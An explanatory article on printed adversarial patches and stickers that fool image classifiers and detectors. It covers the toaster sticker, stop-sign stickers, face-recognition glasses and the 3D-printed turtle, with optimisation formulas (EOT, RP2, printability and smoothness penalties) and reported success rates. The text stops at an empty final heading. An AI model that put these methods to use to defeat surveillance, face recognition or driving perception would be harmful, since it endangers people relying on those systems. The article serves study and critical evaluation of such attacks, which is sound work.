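# Printed stickers and patches that fool image classifiers, and what they show about learned features

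## What is an adversarial patch, and what does it attack?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern computed to make an image-recognition model give the wrong output. The best-known example is a printed sticker that Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed on a table beside a banana in *Adversarial Patch*. A neural network that had labelled the scene "banana" then labelled it "toaster", even though the banana was still in plain view.

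Researchers have also put such patterns on road signs, spectacle frames and clothing, in some cases before the toaster sticker appeared. They have used them to attack models that recognise objects, read signs, identify faces and find people. The attacker changes only the scene in front of the camera, not the software. This can be enough because of how a model gets from an image to a label.

### From pixels to a label

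A classifier is a model that gives a whole image one label, with a probability for each possible label. Its input is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, is 150,528 numbers. For each label, the simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Lecture slides by Dhruv Batra of Georgia Tech work through an example with three labels: cat, dog and ship. The image has four pixels, with brightness values of 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, which give a score of 437.9 after adding a constant of 3.2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, which give a score of −96.8 after adding a constant of 1.1. The model outputs the label with the highest score, which here is "dog".

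A deep neural network has many layers of computation between the pixels and that last weighted sum. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and the final sum uses the last layer's activations instead of raw brightness. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, early layers detect edges and deeper ones respond to increasingly complex patterns. The activations are, roughly, the network's features.

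Scores can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)]

Here sᵢ is the score of label i and k is the number of labels. Suppose the scores are 1 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. The exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1 and 1, which gives the cat 11%, the dog 84% and the ship 4%. If something new in the picture raises the ship's score to 6, the ship gets 95% and the dog drops to 5%, even though the cat and dog scores haven't changed. The probabilities must add up to one, so an attacker who cannot alter the dog in the picture can still make the classifier choose "ship" by adding enough evidence for a ship.

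Engineers set the network's weights by training it on a large set of labelled photographs, gradually adjusting the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, usually J = −log p(correct label). The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near one, and it rises as that probability falls. Training doesn't require the network to be right for reasons a person would accept. If most photographs of ships contain water, for example, the network can use water as evidence for a ship. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, to a classifier, tails and ears are no more natural than any other signal that predicts the label equally well.

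The first adversarial patches targeted convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, so that early layers respond only to local detail and later layers combine it over wider areas. Researchers have since reported attacks on vision transformers too, according to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026). A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and lets every tile exchange information with every other from the start. (Transformer papers also call these tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.)

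A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector finds each object, draws a box around it and labels it, so one photograph may yield a banana, a notebook and a cup. Brown and colleagues thought their sticker fooled classifiers by being more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected a detector to label the sticker a toaster but still find the banana. Hiding a person from a detector therefore requires a pattern made for that purpose, and success against a classifier is weak evidence that a detector would fail too. The road-sign classifiers in the early experiments also had an easier task than a car's camera does, because they received images already cropped to the sign.

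### Which pixels to change

In the four-pixel example, an attacker can use the weights to work out how to change each pixel. Raising the fourth pixel by one level adds 2.0 to the cat's score and nothing to the dog's. Lowering the third by one level reduces the dog's score by 2.1 and the cat's by only 0.1. If the attacker changes all four pixels by one level, each in the direction that narrows the dog's lead, the lead shrinks by 7.1 points.

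A deep network has no single weight linking a pixel to a score, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input describes each pixel's local effect on the loss. The gradient has one entry for each number in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute weight adjustments during training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image instead. Researchers also use this gradient to map the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive.

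The simplest recipe, in the notation of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, is

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

where X is the image, y its correct label, ∇J the gradient and ε the size of the change. Every pixel value moves up or down by ε, whichever makes the correct label less likely. This is an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. For a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label, the target class, puts it in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the target becomes more likely. Kurakin and colleagues repeated this in steps of a single brightness level, and chose as target whatever label the network had rated least likely. They wanted interesting errors. With the many labels of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, an untargeted attack may achieve no more than swapping one breed of sled dog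 for another.

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters and can therefore compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and commonly builds the pattern on another model, hoping it will transfer, meaning that it will also fool the target model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes the two in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge.

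How impressive a reported success is depends on these distinctions. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fooled a classifier on most of its test images by changing one pixel in each. But the images were 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker had full access and computed a new change for each image, and any wrong label counted as a success. A sticker that must produce one chosen label, on any background and on a model its maker has never seen, has to cover far more of the picture.

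### A faint change everywhere, or a bold one in one place

The first attacks of this kind on deep networks were invisible. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to find the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of photographs that the network had classified correctly, changes too faint to notice made it label every image "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51% of the time, whereas changes about a sixteenth as large, optimised against a given model, reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

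Szegedy and colleagues also found that the examples transferred between models. Digits altered to fool one model gave a second model an error rate of 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. The weakness therefore could not be due entirely to one network's training run.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the standard explanation of why such small changes can have a large effect, which is that they add up. If an image has n values and the weights have an average size of m, then shifting every value by ε in the right direction moves the score by εmn. In a full-sized photograph, n runs to the hundreds of thousands, so ε can be too small to notice and still change the score a lot. The attack fails with only four pixels, because the dog leads the cat by 534.7 points and, at 7.1 points per level, the attacker would have to move each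 pixel by more than 75 levels out of 255. In the paper's famous illustration, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence and, after an imperceptible change, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

More than a decade of work has not solved the problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a conventionally trained network labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness to such changes a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved.

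An adversarial patch replaces the pixels in one region of an image, with no limit on how much they can change, and leaves the rest alone. This makes the attack easier to notice but gives it more strength per pixel. Brown and colleagues argued that attackers often gain little from hiding the change, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a passer-by who noticed a bright sticker might take it for art. They also concluded that hardening a model against faint changes does not prepare it for a large local one.

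Another advantage of the patch is that it still works when seen through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether faint changes do too. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and counted how many of the images that had fooled the network no longer did. With randomly chosen images and the careful targeted method, 72% stopped fooling it when the change was up to 16 brightness levels, and 90% when it was up to 4. The cruder one-step method held up better, with 12.5% failing at 16 levels but 61% at 2. Kurakin and colleagues emphasized the images that still worked, which was reasonable because nobody had known whether any would. But the fainter and more finely tuned the change, the less of it reaches the model.

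In that test the attacker also supplied the entire picture, including the background, which is impossible on a street. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) studied stop signs and observed that a vandal can reach the sign but can't control the trees and sky behind it, which change as the car approaches. Any alteration therefore has to stay on the object. It also has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, use only colours that a printer can reproduce, with some error, and be strong enough for the camera's sensor to register. A visible pattern on a limited area meets these conditions far more easily than a faint one spread over the whole view, so Eykholt and colleagues used visible changes designed to look like ordinary graffiti.

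### What counts as a learned feature

Whether the sticker contains the features of a toaster, or shows that the network never learned what a toaster is, depends on what "feature" means, and researchers use the word in more than one way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes two senses. A feature can be a part of the model, such as a single unit or a pattern of activity across many units, or it can be a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content.

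Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image x and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is positive, which means that f tends to be higher for images labelled +1 than for those labelled −1. A classifier is a weighted sum of these functions, and in a deep network the learned features are the activations of the last layer before the scores. A feature does not have to be a property that a person could name or see.

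Usefulness in this sense describes a set of photographs and leaves out whether a particular network uses the feature. Water may predict ships in a collection even if the network doesn't use water to classify them. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict a concept and also that it have a causal role, so that turning it up or down inside the model changes what the model does.

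For studying patches, a learned feature can be usefully defined as a property of the image that a trained network computes and uses as evidence for a label. This definition applies whether the network stores the feature in one unit or across hundreds, and whether or not people have a word for it.

The toaster sticker clearly meets part of this definition. It changes the output, so the network must compute something from it that raises the score for "toaster". The demonstration doesn't show whether what the network detects in the sticker also occurs in photographs of real toasters. It may be a real regularity that training rewarded, perhaps one too subtle for people to notice, which Ilyas and colleagues call a "non-robust" feature. Or it may be a by-product of superposition, the way the network packs many features into limited space. In that case, the pattern would raise the toaster score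 without resembling anything in the training data.

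## How is a pattern made that still works after printing?

A faint adversarial change depends on exact pixel values, and printing disturbs those values more than the attack does. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured both effects in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) while developing printed glasses frames that fool face recognition. A digital attack on the whole face needed to change each pixel by only 1.7 brightness levels on average, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels.

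Distance, angle and light also change the picture, and the attacker can't predict exactly what the camera will capture. The attacker therefore simulates many possible pictures on a computer and looks for one pattern that works well across them.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method expectation over transformation, or EOT. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximises log P(y | x′), the log probability of the target class y, while staying close to the original image. EOT puts a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a change in brightness, between the image and the classifier. It then maximises

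E[log P(y | t(x′))], with t drawn from T

where E stands for the average and T is a range of transformations that the attacker chooses.

Suppose T contains only two views, upright and rotated. Pattern A gives the target class a probability of 0.99 upright and 0.01 rotated, while pattern B gives it 0.6 in both. The mean log probability is about −2.31 for A and −0.51 for B, so B scores higher even though A does much better upright. The logarithm heavily penalises near-total failures. A third pattern with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.3 would have a higher average probability than B (0.645 against 0.6), but a lower mean log probability (−0.61).

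T contains infinitely many views, so the computer estimates the average from a sample. At each step it draws a new batch of transformations, calculates how the pattern's pixels should change for each one, and moves the pattern a little in the average direction. This requires a gradient that runs back through the transformation as well as the network. The gradient is easy to compute for rotation and scaling, because each pixel of the transformed image is a weighted sum of original pixels. Athalye and colleagues noticed that the same holds for a simple rendering of a three-dimensional object in a fixed pose. The rendered image is Mx + b, where x is the object's surface colouring, M specifies which part of the surface each pixel shows, and b is the background. They could therefore optimise the colours of a whole object, such as a 3D-printed turtle, for views from all sides.

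EOT guarantees nothing for transformations outside the range chosen for T. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, along with shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. A wider range generally requires a larger change to the image, and no pattern can withstand a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

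Sharif and colleagues used a narrower form of averaging a year earlier. They optimised each pair of eyeglass frames over a set of photographs of its intended wearer. At every step they also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses move on the nose. This method suited one person facing a camera at a fixed distance, but the frames were of no use to anyone else.

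### The objective for a universal patch

The toaster sticker had to work in scenes its makers had never seen. Brown and colleagues therefore averaged over photographs and positions as well as over transformations of the patch:

p̂ = arg max over p of E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here p is the patch, ŷ the target class, x a photograph from a training set, l a location in it and t a transformation. "Arg max" means the patch with the highest average. The patch application operator, A, rotates and scales the patch according to t, then pastes it into photograph x at location l, covering whatever was there. A mask can trim the patch to any shape.

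In each round of the optimisation, the computer draws a batch of photographs, pastes the current patch into each at a random place, size and angle, and runs the results through the classifier. It calculates the average log probability of "toaster", then uses the gradient to adjust only the patch's pixels to raise that average. Because the same patch appears in every photograph, an adjustment that helps only beside a banana adds little to the average, while adjustments that help in almost every photograph accumulate over many rounds.

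Brown and colleagues pointed out that because such a patch isn't tied to one scene, one person could compute it and share the file for others to print. But they advise keeping the printable copy in their paper within 20 degrees of upright for best results.

### Fitting stickers to a known object

Eykholt and colleagues already knew which object they wanted to alter, a stop sign. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the change δ that minimises

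λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

M is a mask with ones where a sticker may go and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it removes any change to the rest of the sign or the background. The first term penalises the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages the loss J over images xᵢ of the sign. J is low when the classifier f gives the target label y*, for example "Speed Limit 45". Tᵢ aligns the stickers with the sign in each image, so if the sign is tilted, the stickers tilt with it.

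Some of the images are real photographs of signs, taken at different distances, angles and light levels. Others are synthetic variations made by cropping the sign, changing the brightness and applying spatial transformations. Eykholt and colleagues mixed the two because they thought that purely simulated views, as in EOT, could miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing the photographs may be expensive or infeasible for many objects, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to three dimensions. Photographs capture effects that nobody thought to simulate, but only under the conditions in which they were taken.

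RP2 also needs a mask, and Eykholt and colleagues found that its position affected the attack. They supposed that changing some areas of a sign would fool the classifier more easily than changing others, and searched for these weak areas in two stages. In the first, the mask covered the whole sign and the size penalty was the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. In the second, they placed a smaller mask over the areas where the first stage had concentrated the changes, and optimised again with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

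The two norms lead to different patterns. Changing one pixel by 4 units or four pixels by 1 unit each gives an L1 norm of 4. The L2 norm is 4 for the single large change but only 2 for the four small ones, so minimizing L2 tends to spread the change out. Spreading doesn't lower the L1 norm, so minimizing L1 concentrates the change at the pixels where each unit has the most effect, which is useful for finding weak spots.

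The shape of the mask also disguised the stickers. A version spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" fooled the classifier less often than one resembling abstract art, and Eykholt and colleagues suspected that its letters did not line up well with the regions where the classifier was most vulnerable.

### Colours and edges that a printer and camera can reproduce

The non-printability score in RP2 comes from Sharif and colleagues. For one pixel with colour p̂ it is

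NPS(p̂) = |p̂ − p₁| × |p̂ − p₂| × … × |p̂ − pₙ|

where p₁ to pₙ are colours that the printer can produce. The score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. Suppose there is only one colour channel and the printable values are 0.2 and 0.7. A pixel with the value 0.5 costs 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A pixel with the value 0.7 costs nothing, because one of the factors is zero.

To find the printable colours, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour range and photographed it. They got more than 10,000 colours and reduced them to 30 representative ones to keep the calculation manageable. They also recorded how each requested colour came out in print, and used this map to correct the final print.

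Multiplying a pixel's distances to all the printable values can give different penalties to pixels that are equally far from the nearest one. If the printable values are 0.2 and 0.7, a pixel of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while a pixel of 0.5 gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, even though both are 0.2 away from 0.7. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) uses the distance to the nearest printable colour instead, which gives 0.2 for both.

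Athalye and colleagues handled colour error by treating it as another random transformation instead of adding a penalty. They varied the strength of each colour channel during optimisation so that the finished pattern would tolerate inaccurate printing. They thought this suited their 3D printer better than a fixed colour map, because the printer's errors differed from one print to the next. Brown and colleagues did not optimise their patch for printability. They thought this might be why the printed sticker was less effective against a phone app than digital patches had been against unfamiliar models.

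Sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels are another problem, because a camera is unlikely to record them accurately. Sharif and colleagues therefore added a penalty called total variation:

TV(r) = Σ √[(rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

Each term in the sum compares a pixel with its neighbours in two directions. If the pixel differs from one by 0.3 and from the other by 0.4, the term is 0.5. In an area of uniform colour, the term is zero. Minimising the sum replaces fine speckle with smoother blotches, which also look more natural.

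Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, gave a more technical reason for using a small smoothness penalty. Their software shrank a high-resolution patch to fit each person in a photograph and almost never used some of its pixels, so those pixels received hardly any gradient. The penalty ties them to their neighbours, so the optimisation adjusts the whole patch.

### Making the pattern look harmless

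A pattern that works may still look suspicious. Brown and colleagues described a way to disguise it by keeping every pixel of the patch within ε of a picture the attacker picks (‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε). The same kind of limit defines a faint change, but here it applies only to the sticker, which can still differ completely from whatever it covers. In their demonstration, they made the patch resemble a tie-dye pattern and cut it into the shape of a peace sign, and it kept much of its effect.

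Sharif and colleagues disguised their pattern by putting it on eyeglass frames, which people expect to see on a face. The frames covered about 6.5% of the picture and resembled a style that opticians sell as "geek" frames. Each such restriction leaves fewer patterns to choose from, so attackers usually have to give up some strength or size for a better disguise.

### Training on several models

In a black-box attack, the pattern also has to transfer, meaning it must work on a model it wasn't optimized against. Attackers usually improve the odds by averaging over several models, just as EOT averages over several views. This favors patterns that affect all the models over those that exploit a peculiarity of one.

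Brown and colleagues trained one patch jointly on five ImageNet classifiers. For their black-box test, they trained a patch on four of them and attacked the fifth.

Detectors make this harder. A detector scores hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes, and if the patch suppresses only some of them, another can still report the person. Wu and colleagues trained patches to lower all the scores at once, with the loss

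L = E[Σ max(Sᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ + 1, 0)²]

where Sᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the score that detector j gives to box i, and a positive score means that the box contains a person. The sum covers every box of every detector in the group, and the average covers photographs and random transformations. A score of 2 costs 9, a score of 0 costs 1, and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. The patch therefore spends none of its limited capacity on boxes that are already well below the threshold.

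The choice of which score to lower also affects whether a patch works on other detectors. When Thys and colleagues lowered the score for the label "person", the detector tended to give the patch another label instead. In one variant, which also lowered the general score for whether a box contains any object, the patch came to look like a teddy bear. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that never learned the label "teddy bear". Lowering only the general score avoided this problem, but their patches still did not transfer well to a detector of a different design. They suggested training a patch on several designs at once.

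Wu and colleagues trained a patch on several detectors at once, with mixed results. They measured average precision, a standard score for detectors, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Without a patch, the detector YOLOv3 scored 81.6. A patch trained only on its predecessor, YOLOv2, reduced this to 18.1, while a patch trained on three detectors, including YOLOv3 itself, reduced it only to 29.8. On a detector not used to train either patch, the score was 21.1 with both. A patch trained on several detectors has to compromise between them, and a well-chosen single detector can be just as good to train on.

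*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports more favourable results than earlier work. It found that patches optimised jointly on two detectors also substantially degraded the performance of detectors not used in training.

### Which ingredients matter most

For years, researchers combined these ingredients without clearly measuring what each one contributed. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) varied them one at a time and tested the resulting patches from many positions in 3D computer reconstructions of real scenes. Without EOT, a patch that worked in the view it was made for had almost no effect from other positions. Stronger EOT made patches work from a considerably wider range of views, but past a certain point, further increases brought no consistent gain.

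Most of the benefit came from geometric transformations, such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Patches trained only with blur, noise and image compression failed from nearly every position. The smoothness penalty helped slightly, and the non-printability score made little difference.

The patch in that last experiment was rendered and never printed, so the result could show that avoiding unprintable colours weakens the attack only a little, but not how much it helps when a patch is printed. Yuan and Zhang class the score as a requirement for printing, not as a source of robustness to changing views.

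### Image generators and simulated scenes

Researchers still use the core of this method. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026) combines EOT with smoothness and printability penalties to train patches against vision-language models, which process both images and text. The penalties make the patches suitable for printing, but the patches were only digital, so the results don't show whether they work once printed.

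Optimising pixels directly tends to produce garish noise, so several groups now search for patterns using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several such attacks on object detectors, including one that combines the generator with EOT.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, applied the idea to models that steer robots from camera images and written instructions. They start with an ordinary picture, convert it into the generator's compressed internal form and add noise. The generator then removes the noise step by step. After each step, the attack adjusts the result towards a pattern that produces the robot movement the attacker wants, while keeping it near the path that leads back to the ordinary picture. They still average over many camera frames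 and instructions, because a patch that works on one frame may fail as the arm moves.

The method can also work without the target model's gradient. It then tests random variations of the patch, records which movements the model predicts, and uses the results to estimate which changes to the patch would help.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to generate patches for road signs. Its loss function favours patches that match the sign's colours and textures and also cause a wrong label. The patches follow the sign's edge because drivers look mainly at the number or arrow in the middle.

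Other work makes the simulated views more realistic. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed patterns for the surface of a car using a 3D reconstruction built from photographs. In a basic reconstruction, the colour of a point on the car can change with the viewing angle, because the reconstruction doesn't separate surface colour from lighting. An optimiser can then give the same spot different colours from different sides, which ordinary paint can't do. Lou and colleagues separated surface colour from lighting and optimised only the surface colour, which also let them simulate the same pattern under different lighting.

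They also criticised EOT's reliance on the average. A good average can hide views from which the attack always fails, and they found that three earlier methods failed from similar angles. Their version keeps a running difficulty score sᵢ for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and samples combination i with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

which is the softmax function again, with a constant τ that sets how strongly to favour hard cases. With τ = 1 and three views scoring 0.2, 0.2 and 2.2, the hardest view receives about 79% of the samples instead of a third. As the pattern improves there, the score falls and the sampling moves on to other views.

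## What did the first tests on real objects show?

Between 2016 and 2019, six groups tested whether adversarial patterns still work on physical objects. They printed photographs, glasses frames, stickers and a turtle, photographed the results and ran the pictures through a classifier. The researchers had full access to the model in nearly all the tests, and they always chose the objects and viewing conditions.

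### With the camera held still

Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed 102 randomly chosen images for each method and size of change. Printing and photographing cause some errors on their own, so the fair comparison is with photographs of unaltered prints. With the one-step method and a change of 16 brightness levels, the classifier labelled 36.4% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 79.8% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration eliminated more than half of its correct answers.

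The careful targeted method was much stronger on the digital files but much weaker on paper. At 16 levels, the classifier labeled only 1% of the altered files correctly, but it got 60% of the altered photographs right, compared with 71.1% of the unaltered ones. At 4 levels, it got 75.8% of the altered photographs and 76.8% of the unaltered ones right, so the attack had almost no effect.

With the careful method, printing only images that had already fooled the network with high confidence made the attack fail more often. At 16 levels, 87.5% of those images stopped fooling the network, compared with 72% of random ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the method reaches high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, which a photograph doesn't preserve.

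The test also favored the attacker in some ways. Any wrong label counted as a success, the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, and codes in the corners of each sheet let software cut out the pictures exactly. The group also showed several prints to a phone app for image recognition, without having used the app's model to compute the changes. Some labels changed there too, but the group gave no success rate.

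*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone, at limits from 2 to 16 levels. This time, changes computed only on the digital files did not fool the classifier once the images were printed and photographed. When the attack computed its loss on the photographed images instead, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, but those changes worked poorly on the digital files.

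Sharif and colleagues allowed a little more movement. Three of the researchers wore printed glasses frames in a windowless room, at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions and slight changes of pose. The team took 30 to 50 photographs in each session. They had trained two face-recognition networks, building on a published one. The first could tell 10 people apart and the second 143, and both correctly identified the three researchers in every photograph taken without the frames.

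A dodging attack succeeds if the network identifies the wearer as anyone else. Five of the six dodging trials succeeded in at least 97% of the photographs. In the sixth, the standard frames failed every time, but larger ones, covering 10% of the picture, succeeded in 80% of the photographs. The wearer in that trial was the only person in the network's training photographs who wore glasses. Sharif and colleagues suspected that the network had therefore learned to treat glasses as evidence that the photograph showed him, whatever was printed on them.

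Impersonating a particular person, chosen at random, was less reliable. Two trials succeeded in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. These figures count every photograph in which the target was the top match, even at a low probability, but a working access system would normally reject weak matches. Minimum probabilities of 0.85 for one network and 0.90 for the other still allowed about 92% of genuine matches. With those limits, the two perfect trials stayed at 100%, the middle two fell to 48% and 75%, and the weakest two fell to zero.

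The only commercial system in the experiments was Face++, a cloud service, and that test was digital. Sharif and colleagues drew frames onto photographs and submitted them to the service, which they had set up to recognise their own group of ten people. They obtained the chosen name for all four pairs they tried, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. The black-box attack worked, but they never printed those frames. Boing Boing (2016) nonetheless reported that the glasses, at 22 cents a pair, had fooled "industrial-strength" systems with up to 100% success.

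### From changing viewpoints

Athalye and colleagues cited earlier findings that ordinary adversarial examples stop working after small changes in angle or scale, which suggested that real systems might be safe. They tested their own method on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had also attacked. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with optimised colours and photographed each 100 times from many angles.

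The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave it some other wrong label in 16% and labelled it correctly in 2%. For the baseball, whose target label was "espresso", the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier labelled copies with ordinary colours correctly every time. The group had picked both targets at random, so a natural resemblance between turtles and rifles is unlikely to explain the result.

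A caption in the paper describes the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint", which overstates the measured 82%. When the classifier didn't label the turtle a rifle, it often gave a related label, such as "revolver" or "holster". In a simulation with ten objects and 20 random targets for each, success averaged 83.4% with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so some combinations of object and target worked far less well.

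The attacker in this experiment makes a new object and colours its whole surface. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) altered the camera instead, by putting a transparent sheet with six small printed dots over the lens. Because the dots are so close to the lens, each one appears in the picture only as a faint, blurred spot. Below a certain size, shrinking a dot makes its spot fainter but not smaller. This rules out the fine detail that most adversarial patterns contain. The attacker can choose little more than the dots' positions and colours.

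Even so, the dots had a large effect on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues filmed five videos of 1,000 frames each, from various angles and distances. ResNet-50 labeled a keyboard a "mouse" in 55% of the frames, a street sign a "guitar pick" in 61%, and a coffee mug a "candle" in 43%. Across all five videos, it gave the target label in about 52% of frames and the correct one in 27%. The 49.6% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a separate digital attack with ten dots on ImageNet photographs.

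The five videos show only three kinds of object, and neighbouring frames look much alike, so 1,000 frames are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials. The paper also gives no figures for the same scenes without the sticker. However, the classifier labelled 0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of street signs "guitar pick", so it does not normally make this mistake.

This attack requires access to the camera, but a single sticker is meant to work on every keyboard that comes into view. A digital version of the six dots made the classifier label varied ImageNet photographs of keyboards as "mouse" 36% of the time, well below the rate in the video of one keyboard.

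### A sticker beside the object

The toaster sticker requires no access to the object or the camera. When Brown and colleagues placed it beside the banana, the classifier VGG16 switched from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Both figures come from a single scene. The attack was white-box, because they had trained the patch on VGG16 and four other ImageNet models. They also tried the printed sticker in other places but reported no success rate for them.

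The success rates come from digital tests in both the white-box and black-box settings. For each patch size, the researchers pasted the patch at a random position into 400 randomly chosen photographs and counted how often the model gave the target label.

As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster in the same way. A picture of two objects can reasonably be labeled as either one, so if the sticker worked only by adding a second object, the photograph should have done about as well. It did much worse, which means the computed pattern was stronger evidence for "toaster" to these networks than a photograph of a real one.

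There is much less evidence that a printed sticker can fool a model it wasn't designed for. The only such test used Demitasse, an image-recognition app for phones. Brown and colleagues found that the sticker had some effect on the app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture, more than it did in the banana scene.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues ran the tests that came closest to road conditions. They photographed full-sized signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted a view only if the classifier correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position. They then mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign along a straight track at up to 20 miles an hour, and tested every tenth frame of the video.

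The researchers tested several alterations across three classifiers. Two were sign classifiers, one trained on American signs and the other on mostly German ones. For the household objects, they used Inception v3 and tested fewer views, at closer range.

| Altered object | Classifier | Target label | Stationary views with that label | Drive-by frames with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, printed poster over the whole sign | First sign classifier | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
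| Stop sign, abstract-art stickers | First sign classifier | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, graffiti-style stickers | First sign classifier | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| Right-turn sign, poster with altered arrow | First sign classifier | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | – |
| Stop sign, abstract-art stickers | Second sign classifier | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |
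| Microwave, one sticker | Inception v3 | Phone | 9 of 10 (90%) | – |
| Coffee mug, sticker | Inception v3 | Cash machine | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | – |

Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the first classifier gave the sign with abstract-art stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. The second classifier often gave its wrong answer a much higher probability, such as 99% for "Speed Limit 80" from 40 feet.

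Some failures were also partial. The graffiti-style stickers missed their target label only at 10 feet or less, and worked in every view from 15 feet onwards. The classifier labelled the mug "pitcher" in the four views where "cash machine" failed, so it didn't recognise the mug from any position.

The camera viewed the sign from 45 and 60 degrees only at a distance of 5 feet, and it faced the sign directly at 25 feet and beyond. This is roughly the view from a car on a straight road, but the tests did not cover a sign on a distant bend.

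### What the headlines left out

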